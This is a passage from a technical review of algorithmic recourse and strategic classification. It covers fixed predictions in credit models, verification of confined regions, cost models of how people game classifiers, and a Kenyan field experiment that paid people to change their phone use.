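iCARMA's validity looks good until one reads the last column. With two changeable features, nearly everybody gets advice that the classifier would accept, but about half of the resulting profiles are less likely than the ones people started with. The search can't make this trade, so its validity falls instead. With one changeable feature, it found no plausible route to approval for 78% of people. In the real data set, where the network was the only option, random limits lowered validity from 88.0% to 75.3% and plausibility from 95.6% to 88.6%. Soft limits did less damage, although the system still sometimes recommended the change that a person had rated as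 hardest.

The experiment didn't survey any applicants, so its results describe what happens to someone with one or two usable features, but not how many people are in that position. It also draws the limits independently of people's circumstances, which makes them more lenient than real ones, since a person who can't raise her income probably can't add much to her savings either.

### Fixed predictions in three credit data sets

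Banks seldom know their applicants' personal limits, and Kothari and colleagues used only inherent limits, including cases where changing one feature is certain to change another. They tested classifiers on the HELOC data (5,842 people), the German data and the Give Me Some Credit data (120,268 people). For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and two models that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and a random forest. They then listed every input that each denied applicant could reach and checked whether the classifier approved any of them. Because the lists were complete, a fixed prediction here means that no allowed change would get the applicant approved.

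They used these results to grade two older tools for generating advice. AR works only for linear classifiers such as logistic regression, while DiCE works for any classifier. Both can at least partly respect limits on single features, but not limits that tie features together. Such a tool can fail by returning a loophole, which is a recommendation that breaks the limits, or by having a blindspot, which means it returns nothing for a person who does have a way to get approved. All figures in the table are percentages of the people the classifier denied.

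| Data | Classifier | Fixed predictions | Loopholes, AR | Loopholes, DiCE | Blindspots, AR | Blindspots, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 22.3 | – | 42.1 | – | 21.1 |
| HELOC | Random forest | 31.3 | – | 29.5 | – | 19.8 |
| German | Logistic regression | 7.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| German | XGBoost | 7.1 | – | 23.1 | – | 0.0 |
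| German | Random forest | 28.6 | – | 24.0 | – | 3.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 15.6 | 40.7 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 16.5 | – | 34.7 | – | 5.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.2 | – | 57.7 | – | 2.3 |

The share of denied applicants with a fixed prediction depends heavily on the classifier. On HELOC, XGBoost and the random forest have almost the same AUC on test data (0.788 and 0.785), but the random forest leaves 31.3% of denied applicants with a fixed prediction, compared with 22.3% for XGBoost. A lender could therefore choose XGBoost without lowering AUC. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest leaves almost nobody with a fixed prediction, but its AUC is 0.793, compared with 0.844 for the other two classifiers.

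For the HELOC logistic regression, AR returned advice to 85.9% of denied applicants. The advice was impossible for 41.1% of denied applicants, which leaves 44.8% with advice they could follow, at least under the inherent limits. AR returned nothing for the other 14.1%, all of whom had fixed predictions. Another 8.1% also had fixed predictions, so they must have been among the 41.1% who received impossible advice. The remaining 33.0% who received impossible advice could have been approved through other changes.

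Loopholes are more dangerous than blindspots because nothing warns the applicant or the bank. Some would be obvious to a loan officer, but with the HELOC XGBoost model, about 27% of people received advice that changed five or more features at once, which few loan officers could check by eye. A blindspot produces an error message, but the message is the same whether or not the person had a way to get approved. DiCE returned nothing for 42.7% of the people this model denied, and about half of them had a way to get approved.

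Simpler limits miss some of these fixed predictions, but fewer than the main text of Kothari and colleagues implies. The main text says about 99% of people had an apparent way to get approved under one-way and whole-number limits, which doesn't match the appendix. In the appendix, when AR enforced locked features and whole numbers but not one-way change, it returned advice to 99.9% of the people denied by the HELOC logistic regression, and 95.5% of all denied applicants received impossible advice. Adding one-way change reduced the 99.9% to 85.9%. On these figures, one-way limits identify roughly 14 of the 22 percentage points of fixed predictions, and only the remaining 8 need limits that tie features together.

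### Advice with the impossible parts removed

Some methods recommend values taken from real people whom the classifier accepted, rather than from invented profiles. Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, tested whether this makes the advice usable. Luzio labelled each feature as free to change, able only to rise, able only to fall, or fixed. Wherever a method recommended a forbidden change, Luzio restored the original value, kept the rest of the advice and ran the classifier again. Average validity over three data sets (HELOC, Taiwanese credit card defaults and US incomes) fell from 0.993 to 0.409 for the NICE method and from 0.973 to 0.432 for FACE. In the Taiwanese data, NICE's validity fell to 0.115.

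These rates don't measure how often predictions are fixed, because a person whose advice fails after the correction may have another way to get approved that the method never proposed. The labels also apply to one feature at a time, so the test doesn't catch advice that breaks a limit on several features together.

Methods that recommended few changes lost the most validity. NICE changed only 14% of the features on HELOC, which researchers normally consider a virtue, but if one of two or three recommended changes is impossible, the others seldom suffice. Luzio's own method changed 58% of the features, so losing some of the changes mattered less. Its validity was 0.447 when Luzio removed impossible changes afterwards, and 0.572 when the method took the limits into account while choosing whom to imitate. Luzio adds that even 0.572 is too low for deployment.

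In one example from the HELOC data, whether a change counts as possible depends on the labels. The applicant is advised to raise the average age of her accounts from 38 to 74 months. Luzio treats this as impossible, because she would have had to open them three years earlier. But if she keeps her accounts and opens no new ones, the average will reach 74 months in three years, and the HELOC limits of Kothari and colleagues allow it to rise. Both treatments are defensible, because she can't make the change this month but can hardly avoid it if she waits. A tester therefore needs to state the period that the limits cover, which a data dictionary usually doesn't include.

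### Whole regions of fixed predictions

Checking every person in a data set doesn't cover the people who will apply next year. Lawless and colleagues therefore test whole regions, such as all applicants of a certain age with a certain number of dependants. A region is confined if everybody in it has a fixed prediction, and responsive if everybody in it can reach the target output. Their program, ReVer, handles linear classifiers and searches for confined boxes, which are regions defined by a minimum and maximum value for each feature.

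The small loan example, in which the bank denies only people who have applied before and are 60 or over, is enough to show the method. A linear rule with the same outputs approves anybody whose two features add up to at most 1.5. To prove that the box with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ is confined, ReVer has to show that nobody can satisfy all of these conditions at once:

$$x_1 \ge 1, \quad x_2 \ge 1, \quad a_1 \ge 0, \quad a_2 \ge 0, \quad x_1 + a_1 + x_2 + a_2 \le 1.5$$

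The first two conditions place the person in the box, the next two are the one-way limits, and the last is approval. Adding the first four gives $x_1 + a_1 + x_2 + a_2 \ge 2$, which contradicts the last. Farkas' lemma, a result from 1902, guarantees that a proof of this kind exists whenever linear conditions have no solution. Either some $z$ satisfies $Az \le b$, or there are multipliers $y \ge 0$ with $A^\top y = 0$ and $b^\top y = -1$. Multiplying each condition by its multiplier and adding the results gives $0 \le -1$. In the loan example, every multiplier is 2.

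ReVer searches for the edges of the box and the multipliers together, and returns the largest box for which a proof exists. It can then exclude that box and search for the next. Yes-or-no features complicate this because the lemma applies to quantities that vary continuously. HELOC has 42 such features, so proving each combination of their values separately would require more than $2^{42}$ proofs. Lawless and colleagues proved that for most common limits a program can ignore the whole-number requirement without changing the answer, which leaves four cases for HELOC.

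Lawless and colleagues divided the HELOC applicants into 155 regions by the features that cannot change. ReVer certified 54.2% of the regions as responsive and none as confined, so the rest contain a mixture. A tester who checked only the people in the training data would have declared 91.6% of the regions responsive and been wrong about 37.4% of all regions. They also call these errors blindspots, but the errors concern regions, so the rates aren't comparable with those for AR and DiCE. In Give Me Some Credit, 18.3% of 715 regions were confined.

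How much this matters in practice depends on who applies. A region includes every combination of features that satisfies the limits, even if no real person has that combination. In the held-out half of the HELOC data, Lawless and colleagues found that only 1.9% of the regions contained a real person with a fixed prediction whom the check on training data had missed. A bank with millions of applicants would encounter more such people. Another advantage of the method is that it needs no personal data. The audit of Pennsylvania's sentencing score required only the published scoring rule and a list of limits.

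### Clearing a criminal record

In Cheon and colleagues' New York study, the classifier uses 14 features to predict whether defendants released from prison in 1994 will be arrested again within three years. Under the interaction model, the counts of earlier arrests, felonies, misdemeanours, violent offences and fines or probation can fall as low as zero, so the test could erase a defendant's criminal history. If arrests fall to zero, the other counts must too. Defendants can also join treatment and education programmes. Age at release, sex, time served and the records of drug and alcohol abuse cannot change.

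The reported share of fixed predictions, 17.3% of the defendants predicted to reoffend, may be too low. In the follow-up analysis, 5,084 people had fixed predictions, which is 17.3% of all 29,400 defendants. If the reported figure was calculated from all defendants, the share among those predicted to reoffend is higher.

This test is hypothetical because nobody can undo an arrest. It does not show that the other defendants have recourse, since they can't make most of the changes that altered their predictions.

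The result is also weaker than the word "fixed" suggests. The HELOC lists were complete, but in the New York study Cheon and colleagues sampled the changes and counted a prediction as fixed if a statistical test let them conclude that fewer than 1% of all allowed changes succeed, so a few could still succeed. A defendant might have ten arrests, five felonies, five misdemeanours and nothing else on her record. The limits allow 10 × 6 × 6 = 360 shorter or equal records with at least one arrest, and one that is empty. If every change has the same weight, the empty record comes up about 0.3% of the time. If the classifier changed its prediction only for an empty record, her prediction would therefore count as fixed even though clearing her record would help her. With a logistic regression, nearly empty records would often succeed as well, so there may be few such cases. A tester can check each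 defendant by submitting the empty record with each combination of the programmes she could join.

To find the cause of the fixed predictions, Cheon and colleagues removed one constraint at a time and measured how much responsiveness rose:

$$\Delta\rho = \rho_{\text{relaxed}}(x) - \rho_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Cheon and colleagues draw changes from the relaxed action set, mark those that the original limits also allow, and compare how often the marked and unmarked changes reach the target. Allowing age at release and the record of drug abuse to change produced the largest average gains. A defendant can't become younger, but the gains show that for these people the classifier relies on age and drug abuse so heavily that their criminal history hardly matters. The researchers suggest that removing the two features would largely solve the problem, though they did not measure how much this would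 reduce accuracy.

Removing constraints one at a time can miss a cause that involves two of them. Suppose the bank in the loan example approved only people under 60 who had never applied before. For a 63-year-old who has applied before, unlocking either feature alone changes nothing because the other still rules her out, so both values of $\Delta\rho$ are zero. If both are unlocked, one of the four inputs she can reach leads to approval, so her responsiveness rises from 0 to 1/4.

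## How is strategic manipulation specified?

Unlike an ordinary loan applicant, the operator of a bot account chooses changes based on how the classifier will respond to them. Most research on strategic classification specifies this behaviour by stating what people want, what they know and how difficult or expensive each change is, and predicting from this which change they will make. Cheon and colleagues instead list the changes people can make, without specifying their reasons.

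### The best response to a published classifier

The standard model comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. It is a game between a "Jury", which publishes a classifier $f$, and a "Contestant", who knows the classifier and may change the input $x$ before the Jury applies it. The change costs $c(x,x')$, and a positive prediction is worth $\gamma$. The Contestant's best response is the change with the largest benefit net of cost:

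$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \; \big[\gamma f(x') - c(x,x')\big]$$

Here $f(x')$ is 1 for approval and 0 for denial.

Suppose a bank approves everyone with a score of 10 or more, approval is worth 1, and each extra point costs 0.5. An applicant with 9 points would pay 0.5 to gain 1, so she raises her score to 10. An applicant with 7 points would have to pay 1.5, so he keeps his score. At 8 points the cost equals the gain, and Hardt and colleagues assume that indifferent applicants don't change their scores. Everyone above 8 and below 10 therefore moves to exactly 10, because further points cost money and gain nothing.

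The range of scores from which people will move also depends on how the outputs are coded. Hardt and colleagues use +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which makes approval worth 2 instead of 1. At the same cost per point, people up to 4 points below the cut-off would then move. Combining the cost from one paper with the coding from another can make this range wrong by a factor of two.

Some decisions reward every point of a score, as when a lender lowers the interest rate a little for each one. Let the score be $\beta x$ and let a change of size $a$ cost $\frac{c}{2}a^2$, where $c$ is now a number that sets how quickly the cost rises. The person maximises

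$$\beta (x + a) - \tfrac{c}{2} a^2$$

The derivative with respect to $a$ is $\beta - ca$, which is zero at $a = \beta/c$. This is a maximum because the second derivative, $-c$, is negative. With $\beta = 3$ and $c = 1.5$, everybody raises the feature by 2 units, wherever they started. (If the cost is written as $ca^2$, without the half, the shift is $\beta/(2c)$.) Everyone's score rises by the same 6 points, so the ranking of applicants stays the same and the lender could subtract 6 from each score. Subtracting 6 no longer works if $c$ differs between people. Somebody with $c = 3$ raises the feature by only 1 unit and falls behind people with $c = 1.5$ who started with the same score.

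With several features, the model also predicts which one people will change. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) derives the best response to a linear classifier when each feature has a fixed cost per unit. People who change anything change only the feature that adds the most to their score per unit of cost. Suppose an hour of coursework adds 2 points and costs 1, and an hour of test practice adds 1 point and costs 0.49. Practice adds 2.04 points per unit of cost and coursework adds 2, so everyone who changes anything practises. If practice costs 0.51, they all do coursework instead. Because such a small difference in cost can change which feature people choose, the prediction is only as reliable as the evidence for the costs.

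### Choosing the cost function

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Most features of a review are easy to change, so they defined cost as the revenue a spammer loses. Removing a web address from a message, for example, may defeat its purpose. They gave each of 15 features a coefficient of 1 if it was costly to increase, −1 if it was costly to decrease, and 0.1 if it was cheap to increase, and called these values "rather arbitrary". The cost of a change was then

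$$c(x,x') = \max\Big\{0, \; \sum_j \alpha_j (x'_j - x_j)\Big\}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$, measured in standard deviations.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) point out a flaw in this formula in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*. It assigns zero cost to any change whose weighted sum is zero or less. Gaining one standard deviation of followers should have a cost of 1 for a spammer. But if he also adds one standard deviation of web addresses, whose coefficient is −1, the total cost is 0, even though adding web addresses doesn't make followers any easier to gain. Shrivastava and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the maximum to each feature separately, so that one change can't offset the cost of another.

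Levanon and Rosenfeld repeated the spam experiment with a cost function that adds a term for distance. A classifier trained without accounting for gaming was 81% accurate on unchanged data but only about 54% accurate once the inputs could change, where guessing would give 50%. Their method restored accuracy to about 80% over much of the range of costs they tried, but they trained it with the same cost function they used to evaluate it, which gave it an advantage.

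It is less clear how much a wrong cost function matters. Hardt and colleagues added random errors to their coefficients and let the spammers respond according to a different cost function. Their classifier still did better than a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming. But *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* proves that, for a broad class of costs, even a small error can make the classifier useless in the worst case. The two findings are compatible because random errors are seldom the worst possible ones. The paper proposes stating a range of plausible cost functions and choosing the classifier with the best worst-case performance across them. A tester with a fixed classifier can repeat the test across such a range.

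### Radii, graphs and personal abilities

In the bank example, a gain of 1 and a cost of 0.5 per point put every score within 2 points in reach. Many researchers specify this radius directly, without costs. The allowed inputs then form a ball around the starting point $x$, $\{x' : d(x,x') \le r\}$, where $d$ is a measure of distance and $r$ is the radius. This is simple, but an ordinary distance treats getting older and getting younger alike, as already described for loan applications.

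A manipulation graph can distinguish them. Its nodes are the possible inputs, and an arrow runs from $x$ to $x'$ if somebody at $x$ can change to $x'$. In the small loan example, the 63-year-old who can hide her earlier application by using her maiden name has an arrow from (1, 1) to (0, 1). She has none to (1, 0), since she can't become younger. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), a person follows an arrow if it leads to a positive prediction and otherwise doesn't move. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) uses the same rule and adds that people who already have a positive prediction don't move.

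A graph can represent any set of allowed changes, but for a realistic data set it is too large to write out in full. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million nodes. The constraints of an action set are in effect a short way of writing such a graph. Unlike a model with a cost function, a graph does not represent how much people stand to gain. If the bank doubles the size of its loans, a cost-based model predicts that more people will manipulate their scores, but the graph does not change.

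These descriptions are all harder to write when people differ in ways the designer can't see. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) give the example of college admissions, where wealthier students can afford to retake the SAT (a US admissions test) more often, but the college doesn't know how often any one student could. Shao and colleagues therefore give each person their own radius $r$, hidden from the designer, and ask how many mistakes a college makes before it finds a good rule.

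Suppose the college has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which would make no mistakes even after students respond to it. If the college sees each student's original record before it picks a rule, it can limit itself to about 10 mistakes, the base-2 logarithm of 1,000. For each remaining rule, it calculates the distance from the student's record to the nearest record the rule would accept, then uses the rule with the median distance. If this rule wrongly rejects her, the distance was beyond her reach, so the college can discard every rule with the same or a greater distance, because those would have rejected her too. If it wrongly accepts her, the college can discard every rule with the same or a smaller distance. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the remaining rules.

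If the college sees the original record only after picking a rule, it makes 999 mistakes in some cases. If the allowed changes don't form a ball, the worst-case number of mistakes again grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules, even when the college sees the record in advance, because the rules can no longer be ordered by a single distance.

These are worst cases, and they concern learning a rule. Testing a finished classifier is easier, because the tester can try several radii and report the one at which the prediction changes. She still can't tell what share of real students has each radius.

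### When people misjudge the rule

Under exact best response, everybody between 8 and 10 in the bank example moves to exactly 10, so the scores after the change should show a spike at the cut-off and nobody in the two points below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that a break of this kind must appear whenever exact best responders change their features at all. They note that US credit scores, for example, don't show one.

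Two obvious fixes to the model fail. Letting costs differ between people changes who moves but not where they stop. Letting people choose an approximately best change removes the spike, because some people overshoot the cut-off. But nobody stops short of it, so the empty stretch below it remains.

Jagadeesan and colleagues instead propose a noisy-response model, in which each person responds exactly, but to a slightly wrong version of the rule. If the true cut-off is $\theta$, she acts as if it were $\theta + \eta$, where $\eta$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

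With $\sigma = 0.5$, if the applicant with 9 points believes the cut-off is 9.6, she moves to 9.6 at a cost of 0.3 and is denied. If she believes it is 10.4, she moves there at a cost of 0.7 and is approved. If she believes it is 11.2, the move would cost 1.1, so she stays at 9. She is approved only if she believes the cut-off is between 10 and 11, which has a probability of about 48%. For an applicant with 8.2 points, the probability of approval is about 16%. Under exact best response, both are certain to be approved. Applicants who stop short or don't move fill the range below the cut-off, and the spike spreads out.

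Jagadeesan and colleagues considered adding the noise to the final score instead, which would also smooth the distribution. But someone who planned to spend 0.95 on reaching the cut-off might then spend 1.2, more than approval is worth to her. With noise in the perceived rule, nobody spends more than approval is worth to them.

The model is probably too pessimistic about people who know that their information is unreliable. Half of all errors in perception put the cut-off too low, so nobody who has to move succeeds more than half the time. These people could aim a little higher to be safe, but the model doesn't include this option. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* also questions the assumption that people can fully observe the classifier. Jagadeesan and colleagues, however, think responses would be imperfect even if the rule were fully transparent.

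The choice between exact and noisy response affects how strict a decision-maker will be. A bank that wants to approve only people who started with at least 10 points, and expects exact best responses, will raise its cut-off to 12. Qualified people with scores between 10 and 12 must spend up to 1 to get an approval that would be free at a cut-off of 10. Researchers call the average cost to qualified people the social burden. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, for a single feature and under mild conditions, exact best response leads to the highest optimal cut-off, and so the largest social burden, among all models in which nobody spends more than the gain from approval and a lower cut-off never hurts anyone.

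### Gaming or improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge the classifier against the correct category of the original input. Their model therefore assumes that changing the features never makes a person more qualified, and it counts every successful change by an unqualified person as an error. This assumption is sensible for their opening example, in which parents fill an attic with unread books because a school counts the books in the house, but less so for coursework, which may teach the student something.

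Shrivastava and colleagues compare two definitions of error that differ only in this respect. Let $\eta(x)$ now stand for the probability that an applicant with features $x$ repays, and let $x^f$ be her features after her best response to the classifier $f$:

$$\text{err}_{s}(f) = \Pr\big(f(x^f) \ne y_x\big), \qquad \text{err}_{\text{Imp}}(f) = \Pr\big(f(x^f) \ne y_{x^f}\big)$$

The strategic error on the left uses the correct answer $y_x$ for the original features, whereas the improvement error on the right uses a correct answer newly sampled for the new features.

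Suppose an applicant's repayment probability is 0.4 at her old features and 0.6 at her new ones, and the bank approves her after the change. Her action and the bank's output are the same under both definitions, but the approval is wrong with probability 0.6 under the strategic definition, which uses her old features, and 0.4 under the other, which uses her new ones. The second definition assumes that the change causes a third of the people who would have defaulted to repay.

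The best cut-off depends on this choice. Shrivastava and colleagues show that, when the chance of repayment rises steadily with a single feature, the best cut-off is lowest if nobody changes that feature and highest if every change is gaming. If the outcome changes with the feature, the best cut-off lies between those two values or equals one of them.

Their definition rests on the strong assumption that a person who acquires new features also acquires the repayment rate of people who had those features all along. In the attic example, 50 unread books would raise a child's chances to those of children who grew up with 50 more books.

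In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) handle such cases by dividing features into causal and spurious ones. Causal features influence the outcome, while spurious features correlate with it only because something unobserved affects both. In their loan example, income may affect repayment directly, while education may predict it only because the applicant's social background affects both. Effort can improve the outcome if it goes into a causal feature, but is gaming if it goes into a spurious one.

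They prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors once people have responded to it. For example, suppose that an applicant repays if her income in thousands plus a hidden factor $u$ is at least 30, and that $u$ is 5 for some people and −5 for others. Between 25 and 35, the bank can't tell from income who will repay. If it requires an income of 35, and everyone in that range can and will raise her income by up to 10 to reach it, they all repay whatever their $u$. Anyone who stays below 25 would have defaulted, so the bank is right to deny her. But if people can raise their income by only 5, an applicant who earns 27 and has $u = 5$ is still denied, although she would have repaid.

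The result holds only if the range of uncertainty is bounded, people have enough means to leave that range, and the features are divided correctly. The correct division may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. Shrivastava and colleagues designed their model partly to avoid needing it, since the knowledge it requires is often unavailable.

An interaction model describes only changes in features, so a tester has to add a rule for the correct output. The rule is easy for bot detection, because an account run by a program is still a bot after a thousand more tweets. For loans, a tester can split the action set, using changes that affect repayment to test recourse and changes that don't to test gaming. Some actions belong in both sets. Paying off a credit card, for example, may reflect a real improvement in the applicant's finances or may be done with a brother's money.

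### A list of allowed actions

A tester can list the allowed actions without knowing what people want, what a change costs them or how well they understand the classifier. The list covers an operator who finds a weakness by accident as well as one who has studied the detector. If the tester has good information about costs, she can add a spending limit, such as the financial budgets that Kireev and colleagues use for fraud, by including the inequality $c(x, x+a) - B \le 0$ in the action set, where $B$ is the budget.

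For an exact best responder, the two approaches even give the same answer about a single person. Hardt and colleagues note that her output after the best response is

$$f(\Delta(x)) = \max_{x' :\; c(x,x') < \gamma} f(x')$$

She is approved if the classifier approves at least one input she can afford. This is the worst-case responsiveness $\rho^{\max}$, with the affordable changes as the action set. The tester needs to know which inputs she can afford, but not which one she will choose.

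Strategic manipulation can be specified as a best response, which depends on the classifier, or as an action set, which lists the changes people can make and is the same for every classifier. A fixed action set makes classifiers easier to compare, but unlike a best response, it doesn't predict how many people will act.

### The bot-detection study

Cheon and colleagues used a list of this kind to choose among candidate detectors in the bot experiment described earlier. Their data contain 20 features for each of 3,431 Twitter accounts. In the interaction model, an operator can raise the number of tweets to 35,000, retweets to 3,000 and replies to 6,991, and can lower the ratio of followers to followed accounts. The account can also grow older. The number of followers and the software used for posting are fixed, and the number of links changes only through tweeting.

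The candidates were regression models with different penalties on their weights. Of these, 901 used all the features and 370 used only features that operators can't change. As before, a "bot" prediction counts as gameable if at least 5% of the allowed changes turn it into "human". A detector passed if at most 10% of its bot predictions were gameable. Each of four procedures applied its own version of this check, or none, and then selected the detector with the highest AUC on validation data.

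| Procedure | Detectors that passed | Gameable, as reported | Gameable, under the full limits | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gaming | 901 of 901 | 63.0% | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Use only unchangeable features | 370 of 370 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.570 |
| Check with a convex approximation | 687 of 901 | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Check with the full limits | 76 of 901 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.727 |

The convex approximation in the third row gives the worrying result. It fills in the gaps between allowed inputs, which makes the mathematics easier but can admit accounts that are, say, half inactive. A platform that relied on it would have had good reason to deploy the selected detector, although nearly as many of its bot predictions were gameable as when the procedure ignored gaming. The true share was also about 56% on the training and validation data, so the problem was not specific to the test data.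 Adding inputs can hide gaming in this way if most of the added inputs fail, because the successful changes then make up a smaller share of the total.

Checking with the full limits lowered AUC by 0.036, compared with 0.193 for discarding every changeable feature. The smaller loss is worth accepting, but the selected detector only just passed, and a platform with a much stricter limit, such as 5% instead of 10%, might lose more accuracy. The percentages include people whom the detector mislabelled as bots.

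Even these "full" limits are uncertain, because the paper describes them inconsistently. In one appendix, the number of links rises by "at most" as much as the number of tweets. In another, each additional tweet adds "at least" one link. An account that posts 100 more tweets therefore gains 0 to 100 links under the first description and 100 or more under the second. Neither matches Twitter, where a tweet can contain no links or several. In the main text, the number of added links is random. These differences could affect the results. If a detector treats links as a sign of a bot, requiring a link in every added tweet makes tweeting a poor way to evade detection, so fewer predictions will look gameable.

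Account age has a similar problem. According to the appendix on constraints, an account can only get older, and its four age thresholds must change in order. But the table of features for the bot study lists the same thresholds as freely changeable, with no required direction and no link between them. Read literally, the table would let a five-year-old account become new again, or be more than two years old but less than one. The 57.1% and 9.9% figures hold only for whichever version the code enforced.

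## Do people change their inputs as the models assume?

Most researchers have tested the best-response model on simulated people who behave exactly as it assumes. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) instead ran a field experiment in Kenya to see what real people did when their pay depended on a rule.

### Paying people to use their phones differently

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through phone apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented Björkegren and colleagues from making loans, so they built an app that collected similar data and paid cash. They installed it on the phones of 1,557 adults in Nairobi, where it recorded over 1,000 measures of calls, texts, app use and movement.

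Participants received a new offer each week. In some weeks they earned a fixed amount whatever they did. In others the app paid them for a single behaviour, and the researchers chose the behaviour and rate at random. One offer was 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few offers deducted money instead.

Because chance decided who got which offer, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the payments. They estimated costs with the quadratic model described earlier, in which a reward of $\beta$ per action shifts behaviour by $\beta/c$. For one behaviour, their equation amounts to

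$$x^*_{it} = x_i + \gamma_i \, \frac{\beta_{it}}{c} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $x_i$ is what person $i$ does in an ordinary week, $\beta_{it}$ is the payment per action in week $t$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random weekly variation. The cost $c$ depends on the behaviour, and $\gamma_i$ measures how easily person $i$ changes any behaviour. If a payment of 1 cent per text leads a typical person ($\gamma_i = 1$) to send 29 more texts, $c$ is 1/29, or about 0.035.

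| Behaviour | Estimated cost $c$ | Extra actions per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text between 6 and 10 pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| A call with someone not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| One more second of average call length | 3.1 million | almost 0 |

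Björkegren and colleagues found that texts were much easier to change than calls. They also conclude that outgoing communication is easier to change than incoming. The difference is more than twofold for calls but tiny for texts, perhaps because sending a text tends to bring a reply.

Some of these estimates are imprecise. In a simpler analysis, each cent paid per text was associated with 24.5 more texts sent, but the standard error was 16.1, so that result alone could be due to chance. Taken together, the responses to payment are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The very high cost in the last row probably means that the researchers found no clear response, because their method pushes uncertain costs upwards.

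The responses were roughly proportional to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, although people seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards. This supports the $\beta/c$ formula for rules that reward every extra action. It doesn't test whether people best-respond to a cut-off, where a change earns nothing until it is large enough.

The experiment also provides little evidence about links between features. Paying people for missed incoming calls led them to send more texts, possibly to ask friends to ring. But only 5.4% of all such cross-effects were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The researchers set all these effects to zero in their model, so testers need other evidence to learn whether changing one feature also changes another.

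People differed a good deal in how easily they changed their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability changed twice as much for the same payment as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found changes only 9% easier than the rest, so most of the variation came from traits the researchers had not measured. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also varied more between people. A rule that relies on texts therefore changes both everyone's text count and how people rank.

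### Whole rules, secret and disclosed

In the last weeks, the app paid people according to what it guessed about them. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". Other rules targeted traits such as intelligence, marital status or technical skill. The researchers compared a standard rule, which assumes that behaviour stays the same, with a manipulation-aware rule, which allows for the estimated costs of changing it. For income, the standard rule added 0.625 shillings per call made, subtracted 0.395 per text sent and added 0.065 per text received. The manipulation-aware rule kept most of the weight on calls (0.542), reduced the deduction per text sent to 0.107 and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to change.

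In one experiment, some participants saw only the target and the reward, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. Without the formula, 61.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the wrong direction for earning more, compared with about a quarter when participants had the formula. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite this experiment to support their noisy-response model, in which people respond to a slightly wrong version of the rule.

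Even with the formula, the responses to a single rule were too noisy to test the model closely. The estimated costs imply that a typical person facing the standard income rule would send 11 fewer texts and make 1.3 more calls. The observed averages were 17.5 fewer texts (standard error 11.0) and 13.7 more calls (standard error 12.9), which are compatible with both the prediction and no response.

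The main result pools all the rules. The error in the table is the root-mean-square gap between what the app paid people and what they should have received given their true characteristics.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rule perform 23% worse. The manipulation-aware rule performed 11% worse when disclosed than when secret. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% loss for it because they compare it with the secret standard rule's $3.78. Among disclosed rules, the manipulation-aware ones did $0.51 better than the standard ones (p = 0.021). For the income rule alone, the difference was $0.19, which could easily be chance.

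The losses were 17% and 6% in the July 2023 version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, and 23% and 9.3% in the October 2025 version. The four pooled errors underlying the later figures are the same in the online appendix of August 2026 (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2026).

A check in that appendix weakens the 23% figure. It excludes people whom the app had earlier paid for one of the behaviours in the rule, since they may have had practice. Among the others, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure appeared to help. The first number has a standard error of $0.45, so the difference may be due to chance. The manipulation-aware rule still had a lower error when disclosed, at $4.11, so the evidence for its advantage looks stronger than the evidence that disclosure reduces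 accuracy.

The choice of targets may also have favoured the new method, because the researchers preferred targets for which the two rules differed enough. And the rules were weak predictors. Even when people had no reason to change their phone use, it explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

The behaviour model ranked the rules better than it predicted their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, when the actual error was $4.64, but it came close for the manipulation-aware rule (predicted $4.02, actual $4.13). When the researchers removed the unexplained differences between people from the model, it ranked disclosed rules no better than assuming that nobody responds. A best-response model with one cost for everybody would therefore have been of little use here.

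### Mistakes by people who can see the weights

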